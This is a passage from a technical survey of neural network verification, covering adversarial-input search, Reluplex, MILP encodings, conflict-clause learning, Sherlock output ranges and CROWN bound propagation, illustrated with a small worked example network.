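*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) treats the search for adversarial inputs as a game between two players. The first player picks a feature of the image, and the second picks a pixel in that feature and changes it. In the experiments, the players cooperate to find the smallest change that alters the label. The features come from SIFT, a computer vision method that finds distinctive parts of an image without a neural network. The program, SafeCV, therefore needs only the network's outputs and, unlike DLV, doesn't search the hidden layers.

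SafeCV was fast enough to test a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights. It took about 0.3 seconds per image and needed to change an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light green with 90% confidence. Wicker and colleagues also printed an adversarial picture of a traffic light, made for a different network, and photographed it from several angles and distances, but the network still misclassified it.

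*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) extended the game in a program called DeepGame. DeepGame uses Monte Carlo tree search to find adversarial inputs, which give upper bounds on the pointwise robustness. For lower bounds it uses A* search, which always expands the most promising position. It ranks positions by their distance from the seed plus the least further distance that could change the label, much as GeoCert can rank its facets. The lower bound rises each time the program finishes checking every position up to some depth.

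Wu and colleagues also let the players compete. The second player still looks for the smallest change that alters the label, but the first picks features to make that change as large as possible. The result shows whether the image has at least one feature where no change of a given size alters the label. For one picture of a ship divided into ten features, the program found adversarial inputs in every feature at Euclidean distances above 1.75, and proved that at least one feature was robust at 0.48.

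DeepGame improved greatly on DLV as an attack. Wu and colleagues compared several programs on the first 1,000 test images of two datasets, and the table gives the average number of pixels each program changed. L0-TRE is another program that tries to change as few pixels as possible.

| Program | MNIST pixels | MNIST seconds | CIFAR-10 pixels | CIFAR-10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
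| Carlini–Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

For this comparison, however, DeepGame used a version of A* that deliberately overestimates the remaining distance. This steers the search towards likely adversarial inputs but gives up the guaranteed lower bound, so the speed in this comparison was achieved without that guarantee.

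### Guarantees from a Lipschitz constant

DLV had no practical way to check that its steps were minimal. In their 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues credit the two game-based papers with showing that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee that the steps are minimal. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. The margin of the example network has a Lipschitz constant of 8, the same limit that speeds up GeoCert's search.

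Every input in the square is within half a step of some grid point. Its margin can therefore be lower than the grid point's by at most 8 × ½ = 4 times the step size. If every grid point has a margin of at least four times the step size, no adversarial input can hide between them. This turns a finite check into a proof:

| Radius | Lowest margin on the grid | Largest step that gives a proof | Grid points |
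|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 49 |
| 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1,225 |

The number of grid points rises sharply as the radius approaches the pointwise robustness of 0.175. It also rises exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the step multiplies the number of points by roughly four for two inputs and by roughly 2^784 for 784 pixels. A Lipschitz constant that is higher than necessary requires smaller steps and therefore more points.

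Wu and colleagues use the same condition to bound the error in their estimate of the pointwise robustness. With L-infinity distance, the nearest adversarial grid point should be at most half a step farther away than the nearest adversarial input. But except in borderline cases, the condition fails in any region that contains an adversarial input, however fine the grid. Such a region also contains inputs where two scores tie, each within half a step of a grid point whose margin is too small to satisfy the condition. The condition can therefore prove that a region is safe, but it is of little use for measuring the distance to an adversarial input. In the example network at radius 0.2, no step size satisfies the condition.

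The bounds DeepGame reached in practice were far apart. For one handwritten 4, the program found an adversarial input at a Euclidean distance of 2.84 and proved that none existed within 0.012, so the upper bound was more than 200 times the lower bound. Each step of the A* search took minutes at first and could take hours as the tree grew. Wu and colleagues prove that the bounds eventually converge, but convergence requires exploring a tree that they estimate has about 1000^20 nodes even for small images.

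It is unclear whether any current tool still searches layer by layer as DLV did. Liu and colleagues wrote a teaching version of DLV for their survey, but its guarantee differs from DLV's because it is sound without the assumption of minimal steps and is not complete. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying convolutional networks, builds instead on Reluplex, which gives the solver the whole network and does not depend on a grid.

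## Solving the whole network exactly

A solver can take the constraints for every layer at once, including the "or" for each hidden unit, whereas DLV works layer by layer. The solver then works through the possible cases until it finds a counterexample or proves the property by ruling out every case.

### An early method with three hidden units

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella verified a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. Its three hidden units used the sigmoid function instead of ReLU. Linear inequalities cannot describe a sigmoid exactly, so Pulina and Tacchella covered its curve with boxes of width p. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 across each box.

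The boxes are a relaxation, so a counterexample found in them may be false. Pulina and Tacchella's program, NeVer, therefore refines the boxes as needed:

1. Ask the solver HySAT whether any input to the boxed network can push the output past the bounds. If none can, the bounds hold.
2. Otherwise, HySAT returns a small range for each input. Run the real network on the midpoint of these ranges. If the output breaks the bounds, report a counterexample.
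3. If it does not, divide p by 1.1 and return to step 1.

All the positions in the training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. NeVer proved in 11 rounds and about six seconds that the network's output stays within 0.575 metres. It also found a counterexample to a bound of 0.55 metres. Starting with coarse boxes saved much time. For a bound of 0.65 metres, boxes of width 0.5 were enough, and HySAT finished in 0.13 seconds. With boxes of width 0.005, the same proof took about 27 hours.

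The false counterexamples were also useful as training data. Pulina and Tacchella added one to the training set with its correct position, retrained the network, and then did the same with a second. The retrained network's output provably stayed within 0.355 metres. For ten comparison networks that received a random input in the second round instead, the best bound was 0.4 metres.

### Two cases in the example network

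A ReLU network needs no boxes, because each unit is exactly linear once the solver has fixed it as active or inactive. The example network has two hidden units and therefore four cases, but h1 is active throughout the squares of radius 0.17 and 0.2. This leaves the two cases from BaB-Attack's split on h2, each of which is a linear program:

| Radius | Lowest margin, h2 inactive | Lowest margin, h2 active | Verdict |
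|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 | −0.2, at (0.6, 0.4) | Broken |
| 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.04 | Proved |

At radius 0.2, the margin can fall below zero only if h2 is active. At radius 0.17, it cannot fall below zero whether h2 is active or inactive, which proves that the square contains no adversarial input. Bounding h1 and h2 separately at this radius gives a lower bound of only −0.3 on the margin, which leaves the property undecided.

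A network with 300 hidden units has up to 2^300 cases, so a practical solver has to avoid nearly all of them.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex algorithm. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside the variables' bounds, and the algorithm corrects those that do one at a time. When it cannot change a variable's value freely, it rewrites the equations so that it can, in a step called a pivot.

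Reluplex treats a unit's value before the ReLU, z, and its value after, h, as separate variables. It lets them disagree for a while and repairs them later:

1. Set every variable to zero.
2. If a variable is outside its bounds, move it back, with a pivot if necessary. If the other variables leave no room for this, the case has no solution.
3. If all the bounds hold but some unit has h ≠ max(0, z), change z or h so that they agree. This may push other variables out of bounds, so return to step 2.
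4. If the same unit has needed repair five times, split the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0.
5. Stop with a counterexample when all the bounds and units are correct, or with a proof when every case has failed.

On the example network, this procedure can find (0.6, 0.4) without splitting. Suppose the solver must find an input within radius 0.2 whose margin is −0.2 or lower. To keep the example short, the search starts at the seed instead of zero:

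| Step | (x1, x2) | z1 and h1 | z2 and h2 | m | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | −0.2 and 0 | 0.6 | m is too high |
| Raise h2 to 0.2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | −0.2 and 0.2 | −0.2 | h2 does not match z2 |
| Raise z2 to 0.2 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.2 | −0.2 | None |

The last step needs pivots, which solve z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the inputs, giving x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/2. Raising z2 to 0.2 while keeping z1 at 1 moves the input to (0.6, 0.4).

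Reluplex also tightens the variables' bounds as it runs, which can fix a unit as active or inactive without a split. At radius 0.17, h1 is at least 0.66. A margin of zero or less therefore requires 4·h2 ≥ 0.26, so h2 must be positive and its unit active. Only one case remains, and it has no solution. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for tighter bounds to fix all the others.

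Reluplex can also trace contradictory bounds to an earlier split. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once, without trying their other cases.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

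### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version of the system looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks can replace the table and needs less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

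General-purpose solvers struggled with even simple questions about these networks. Katz and colleagues posed eight questions, each with a solution, and set a four-hour limit per question. Z3 and another SMT solver, CVC4, solved none of them. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three within about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

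They then checked ten safety properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 broken | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
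| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken | 11 hours |

The 35 violations did not lead to a redesign, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the developers considered this acceptable. The counterexample to the last property was a real fault. It confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table also seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

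For every property, Reluplex nested an average of 69 or fewer splits, although each network has 300 units. But proofs took much longer for larger regions. Around one input, Reluplex proved robustness at radius 0.01 in six seconds and at radius 0.1 in four hours. Around another, it proved robustness at radius 0.025 and found an adversarial input at 0.05.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network. They prove it is NP-hard by turning 3-SAT, a known NP-hard problem, into a question about a ReLU network.

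A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not r" as 1 − r. For a condition with terms t1, t2 and t3, it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − t1 − t2 − t3)

Each condition has a value y, which is 1 if at least one of the condition's terms is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these values, so with n conditions it reaches n only if all of them hold. A method that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

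A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the proof has to exclude. For each input x and a small number ε, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition does not exclude x = 0.5, which gives 0. Requiring the result to equal ε repairs the proof, since only x = 0 and x = 1 then qualify.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size. It does not rule out a solver that is fast on most networks people use.

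### One 0-or-1 variable for each undecided unit

A MILP solver can also search every case. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each unit's z over the whole input region. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. Only the undecided units need an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

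h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z.

In the example network at radius 0.17, z1 lies between 0.66 and 1.34, so h1 needs no extra variable. z2 lies between −0.54 and 0.14, so h2 needs one, a. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The lowest margin is then −0.02, which neither proves the network robust nor shows that an adversarial input exists. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately and gets margins of 0.26 and 0.04, the same as in the two cases above.

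Tight limits reduce the number of undecided units and bring the lowest margin from the first linear program closer to the true one. If the solver used the looser limits −1 and 1 for z2, which hold for all inputs between 0 and 1, the first linear program would give a lowest margin of −1.68 instead of −0.02. This gap hardly matters with one undecided unit, but with hundreds, a solver using loose limits must explore many more cases before it can discard any.

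Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute the limits in stages. They first use interval arithmetic, which combines the extreme values of the previous layer, then solve linear programs only for units that are still undecided. On a handwritten-digit network with 4,804 units, at radius 0.1, the full method took 3.5 seconds per image. Computing the limits over all possible images, instead of only those within the radius, raised this to 58 seconds. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric limit, −M and M, raised it to 77 minutes.

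The number of undecided units can matter more than the size of the network:

| Network | Units | Undecided units per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional, trained with a provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Digits, same design, trained on PGD images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Digits, larger convolutional, trained with a provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Digits, one hidden layer, trained with a different bound | 500 | 298 | 312 |
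| CIFAR-10, residual, trained with a provable bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 |

The radius was 0.1 for the digit networks and about 0.03 for the CIFAR-10 network. On the first network in the table, the solver resolved every test image. It found that 4.38% were already misclassified or had an adversarial input, and it proved the rest robust. On the 500-unit network, it reached its 20-minute limit for 16% of the images, so that share could be from 14.4% to 30.8%.

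The table does not show that the method would work on an ordinary network with 107,496 units. The network of that size in the table mislabels 73% of the test images before anyone alters them, and those images need no search. All five networks were also trained for robustness, which tends to leave fewer units undecided.

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by setting its smallest weights to zero. Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of the second-layer weights in the 500-unit network. Its error rate on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, and the share of images on which verification timed out fell to 3.2%. Any proof then applies only to the simplified network.

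### Exact pointwise robustness

The same constraints can give the exact pointwise robustness if the solver minimises the distance from the seed instead of fixing the radius. The linear program of Bastani and colleagues also minimises this distance, but here the solver allows every rival label and both cases of every ReLU. In the example network, a = 0 gives 0.3, the same as the linear program, and a = 1 gives 0.175, so the solver returns the smaller value, 0.175.

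Minimising the distance can be harder than checking one radius, because the bounds l and u must hold for every distance the solver might consider. A user can instead check one radius at a time to narrow the interval that contains the minimum distance. On small digit-classification networks, Tjeng and colleagues found exact distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than the published times for Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another group's experiments, so part of the difference may come from the use of different computers.

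MILP remains in use. Dutta and colleagues' program Sherlock uses it to compute output ranges, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses it for smaller networks.

### Learning from failed cases

Marabou (the successor to Reluplex) and the newer verifier NeuralSAT have adopted techniques from SAT solvers, which decide whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold. The most important technique is the conflict clause, a rule the verifier records to forbid a combination of active and inactive units that has no solution. For example, if there is no solution with unit 5 inactive and unit 12 active, the rule is "unit 5 active or unit 12 inactive". If the verifier later makes unit 5 inactive, it immediately makes unit 12 inactive too.

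Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe how NeuralSAT uses these rules:

1. Choose an undecided unit and make it active or inactive.
2. Apply the recorded rules, which may fix other units.
3. Use linear programming and bounds on the output to test whether a counterexample is still possible. The bounds may fix more units.
4. If none is possible, work out which choices caused the failure, record a rule against them, and go back to the latest choice that the rule leaves open.
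5. If no choice remains to undo, report a proof.

In the example network at radius 0.17, NeuralSAT could first assume h2 is inactive. The margin is then at least 0.26, so the solver records the rule "h2 is active". With h2 active, the margin is at least 0.04. No choice remains to undo, so the property holds.

NeuralSAT also restarts when a search takes too long, discarding its choices but keeping the rules, and then tries the units in a different order. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 hard problems about networks with 9,000 to 49,000 units. NeuralSAT proved 58 properties with up to three restarts and 38 without any. Both versions recorded rules, so the experiment measures the benefit of restarting, not of the rules.

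A rule that names c of a network's n units eliminates 2^(n−c) combinations, so short rules are much more useful than long ones. The largest network that Duong and colleagues tested had 62,464 units, and the average rule named 16 of them. A rule of that length eliminates 2^62,448 combinations, which is only one in 65,536 of the total.

A proof that a case has no solution can be used to shorten the rule that excludes that case. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. When Marabou finds that a case has no solution, it produces a weighted sum of the constraints that leads to a contradiction. PICID traces which choices this sum depends on and leaves the others out of the rule. If the solver has fixed eight units but the contradiction uses only two of them, the rule names only those two.

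*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses rules learned in one problem to help solve the next. A rule learned at one radius also holds at any smaller radius, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. In the example network, the search at radius 0.2 shows that h2 cannot be inactive at any adversarial input, so a later search at radius 0.17 can skip the case where h2 is inactive. Rules learned at 0.17 can't safely be reused at 0.2, because a case with no solution at the smaller radius may have one at the larger. Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks, including the search for the largest safe radius. It made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

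Marabou and NeuralSAT suit networks of different sizes. In the 2023 experiments, Marabou did well on the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, partly because they have only five inputs, so it can divide the input region into smaller parts. The number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so dividing the region does not work for images. Marabou failed to run on the larger image classifiers, while NeuralSAT proved properties of networks with tens of thousands of units.

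NeuralSAT entered the 2026 competition, but Marabou did not. The benchmarks that year included one based on VGG16, the network with 138 million parameters that DLV had searched. The α,β-CROWN team entered every benchmark, though that does not mean it solved them all. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. A small region may leave few units undecided even in a very large network, while Tjeng and colleagues' solver failed on many images with 298 undecided units.

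## Proving bounds on a network's outputs

An exact solver answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the margin can fall below zero. An engineer who uses a network to control a machine may instead want to know the full range of outputs the network can produce. The range also shows whether a seed is robust, because a seed is robust if the lowest margin in the region is above zero. Finding that minimum exactly is as hard as answering the yes-or-no question, so most current verifiers start with a lower bound that is easier to compute and tighten it only where necessary.

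### The output range problem

Dutta and colleagues define the problem for a network with one output, an input region described by linear inequalities, and a tolerance δ greater than zero. A solution is an interval [ℓ, u] that meets two conditions:

- Every input in the region gives an output between ℓ and u.
- The true minimum is at most ℓ + δ, and the true maximum is at least u − δ.

Without the condition on δ, an interval from minus a billion to a billion would usually be a valid solution. In the example network at radius 0.2, the margin ranges from −0.2 at (0.6, 0.4) to 1.0 at (0.6, 0.8), so with δ = 0.001, the interval [−0.201, 1.001] is a valid solution.

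A search alone cannot guarantee such an interval. Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local optimum. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any architecture. They prove that it converges to the true extremes, but only in the limit. After any finite number of steps, its interval runs between two outputs it has computed, and the true range may be wider. On the example network, a run that never came near (0.6, 0.4) might return a minimum of 0.2.

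### How Sherlock certifies a range

Dutta and colleagues' program, Sherlock, combines a local search with a MILP solver. To find the minimum, it proceeds as follows:

1. Pick any input in the region.
2. Compute the gradient there, and solve a linear program for the lowest output in that input's linear region. Repeat from the new point until the output stops falling.
3. Ask the MILP solver for any input whose output is lower than the best so far by at least δ.
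4. If the solver finds one, go back to step 2 from that input.
5. If none exists, report the best output minus δ as the lower bound.

The proof comes entirely from the last MILP query. The local search only reduces the number of queries, by giving each one a good starting value. Sherlock finds the maximum in the same way, with the directions reversed.

At radius 0.2, starting from the seed and with δ = 0.001, the search for the lowest margin could run like this:

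| Step | Input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| Linear program in the top wedge | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| MILP: is there a margin of 0.199 or less? | Yes, for example (0.58, 0.42) | −0.04 |
| Linear program in the right wedge | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.2 |
| MILP: is there a margin of −0.201 or less? | None | – |

The local search stops at (0.2, 0.4), the corner where the one-step gradient attack also gets stuck. The MILP solver then has to move to the right wedge, because no point in the top wedge has a margin below 0.2. The final query proves a lower bound of −0.201.

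Every round lowers the best output by at least δ, so the search must end. Here, the margin falls by 0.8 in total, which allows at most 800 rounds, but two MILP queries are enough. In Dutta and colleagues' tests on random networks, the search averaged between 2 and 24 iterations depending on the kind of network, although one network needed 407.

### From score ranges to robustness

Dutta and colleagues also used ranges to prove robustness. They trained a digit classifier with 350 hidden units, chose an image of a 5, and allowed changes to a block of 5 × 10 pixels in its top left corner. Sherlock computed a range for each of the ten scores. The score for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4. The highest score any other digit could reach was 5.71, for the digit 3, so the network labels the image a 5 under every allowed change.

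If no combination of scores from the separate ranges would put a label on top, that label is impossible anywhere in the region. But the scores vary together, so a combination that would put the label on top may never occur. The paper therefore overstates the general rule when it says that a label is possible somewhere in the region if and only if such a combination exists.

The example network shows this at radius 0.15. Treat h1 as the score of the right class and 4·h2 + 0.4 as the score of its rival, so that their difference is the margin. The right class scores between 0.7 and 1.3, and the rival between 0.4 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, yet the label cannot change:

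| Input | Score of the right class | Score of the rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.45) | 0.7, its lowest | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 1.0 | 0.8, its highest | 0.2 |

Both ranges are already exact, so the solution is to bound the margin itself. A margin, like a score, is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so a verifier can treat it as the network's only output. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) does this by merging the property into the last layer. Sherlock would then report a lower bound of 0.199, which proves robustness. This takes no more work than comparing ranges. With ten classes, it requires nine minimum margins, while comparing ranges requires the right class's lowest score and the nine rivals' highest scores.

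### What Sherlock could handle in 2017

Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex on 1,400 randomly generated networks, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Sherlock found the range for 953 of them and Reluplex for 337.

The comparison was uneven. Reluplex does not compute ranges, so Dutta and colleagues had to call it repeatedly and narrow the interval by bisection. They partly compensated by stopping at a tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Many of the Reluplex runs also ended early with an error. Reluplex completed only 3 of 100 very sparse networks with 80 hidden units, each of which took Sherlock about a hundredth of a second. The results are therefore better evidence about that early version of Reluplex than about its method.

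On six networks trained to imitate functions of two inputs, Sherlock found each network's output range within ten minutes, including the range for a network with 1,500 hidden units. Reluplex exceeded a one-hour limit on four of the six. For a controller with three inputs and 500 hidden units, Sherlock proved that the control signal stays between −2.688 and 3.003.

The number of nonzero weights mattered as much as the number of units. Sherlock solved 99 of 100 random networks with 250 hidden units when 5% of the weights were nonzero, but none when 50% were.

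*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) reduces the number of units a MILP solver has to handle by merging groups of units into single units whose weights are intervals. Each interval covers all the original weights, multiplied by the number of merged units that feed into the connection. For example, if two pairs of units are merged, the four weights between them, 7, 8, 10 and 11, become the interval from 14 to 22. The smaller network's output range always contains the original's, so the bounds remain valid.

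Merging units makes the bounds less precise. Merging h1 and h2 in the example network gives one unit with an output weight anywhere between −8 and 2. At radius 0.2, the margin's range grows from [−0.2, 1.0] to [−11.6, 2.4]. In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's experiments on the ACAS collision avoidance networks, keeping more units gave tighter ranges but took longer. The ranges also varied considerably depending on which units were merged.

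### Intervals and the triangle relaxation

Interval arithmetic gives a sound bound with the least computation. In the example network, it bounds h1 and h2 separately. For a radius r between 0.1 and 0.2, h1 is at least 1 − 2r and h2 is at most 2r − 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 1.4 − 10r, which proves robustness at any radius below 0.14.

A linear program can do better by keeping track of how h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. It needs linear inequalities for each ReLU. If z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the tightest ones are:

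h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, they enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU, and its upper side is the straight line between the ReLU's values at l and u. The triangle is a relaxation because it contains every point on the ReLU between l and u, along with many others.

At radius 0.15, z2 lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so h2 ≤ (z2 + 0.5)/6. The linear program's lowest margin is at (0.25, 0.45), where h1 = 0.7 and z2 = −0.2. The triangle allows h2 to be as high as 0.05 there, which gives a bound of 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. The real h2 at that point is 0 and the real margin is 0.3, but the bound is still positive, so the proof succeeds. At radius 0.17, the triangle allows h2 = 0.07 at (0.23, 0.43). The proof fails because the bound is −0.02, the same value that the MILP solver's first linear program gives.

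| Radius | Interval bound | Triangle bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.17 | −0.3 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

For a radius r between 0.1 and 0.2, the triangle bound is 1 − 6r, so it proves robustness below 1/6, or about 0.167. Splitting on h2 proves robustness at every radius below 0.175, the distance to the nearest adversarial input.

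At radius 0.2 the triangle bound happens to equal the true minimum, but the linear program can still return an input that does not attain that minimum, such as (0.2, 0.4), where the relaxed margin is −0.2 and the real margin is 0.2.

### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every unit and every margin is slow on a large network. Linear bound propagation avoids the solver. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a single straight line, until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. The best-known version is CROWN. At radius 0.15, it works as follows:

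1. Start with m = h1 − 4·h2 − 0.4.
2. Replace h1 with z1, since this unit is always active. Replace h2 with (z2 + 0.5)/6, the top of its triangle, because h2 has a negative weight and a high h2 lowers the margin.
3. Substitute z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. This gives m ≥ (1/3)·x1 + (5/3)·x2 − 0.733.
4. Find the lowest value of this expression in the square. It is 0.4 at the seed and falls by at most 0.15 × (1/3 + 5/3) = 0.3, so the bound is 0.1.

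In a deeper network, the program repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer. These steps require limits l and u for every hidden unit. The program can find them by treating that unit as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the running time of one backward pass as comparable to that of computing a gradient. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

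The improvement over interval arithmetic comes from cancellation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same two sums as in the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, for inputs between −1 and 1. Adding the sums gives 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats the two sums as independent, even though they share inputs. In a deep network, such errors multiply from layer to layer.

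When a unit has a positive weight in a lower bound, the program needs a line below the ReLU, and h ≥ α·z is valid for any α between 0 and 1. The same choice of α arises for h2 when the program computes an upper bound on the margin. At radius 0.2, α = 1 gives an upper bound of 3.0, while α = 0 gives 1.0, the true maximum. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bound. It can stop at any time because every choice of slopes in this range gives a valid bound.

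### The limits of relaxing one unit at a time

These methods cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation allows, even with better slopes or a better solver. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of existing methods all approximate the same problem, in which each nonlinear layer is replaced by its own best convex relaxation. For ReLU layers, that is the triangle. To measure how much this limit matters, they solved the problem exactly for many digit and photograph classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

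Solving the relaxation exactly improved only slightly on the quick approximations. PGD found adversarial inputs at distances still 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the relaxation could prove safe. Much of this gap came from the proofs rather than from weak attacks, because the relaxation's estimates of how many images were vulnerable also remained well above the exact answers from a MILP solver.

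A tighter relaxation has to use more information than the limits on z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one unit at a time, but takes all the inputs to that unit into account. In the example network at radius 0.17, this adds two inequalities:

h2 ≤ (7/17)·(x1 − 0.23) and h2 ≤ (7/17)·(0.77 − x2)

At (0.23, 0.43), the triangle allowed h2 = 0.07, but the inequality for x1 forces h2 to be 0. The lowest relaxed margin rises from −0.02 to 0.04, which is the true minimum, without any splitting.

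Other methods relax several units jointly, but even this does not always give exact bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, using a small network whose first hidden layer has two units, u1 and u2. Its inputs can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1), which any convex relaxation of that layer must include. The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the inputs can produce. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less instead of 1, however many units in a layer it considers together. Mao and colleagues also show that the error can be arbitrarily large on other networks.

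Whether a relaxation is exact also depends on how a network computes its function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that any monotone piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by a network for which even interval arithmetic is exact. By contrast, Mao and colleagues cite a proof that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. They show that adding suitable units to a network without changing its function, or dividing the input region into parts, can make joint relaxations exact. Current verifiers mostly rely on dividing the input region.

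### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound, the method BaB-Attack uses to search for adversarial inputs. To prove a bound, α,β-CROWN has to rule out a violation in every case.

The program can split either the inputs or the units. Li and colleagues describe a rule for inputs that picks the one with the largest product of its width and its coefficient in the linear bound. In the example network at radius 0.17, that bound is

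m ≥ (3·x1 + 31·x2 − 14.36)/17

Both inputs have the same width, so the rule picks x2 and splits it at 0.6. The margin is at least 0.43 in the upper half and 0.04 in the lower half, which completes the proof. Images have too many inputs for this, so the program usually splits units instead.

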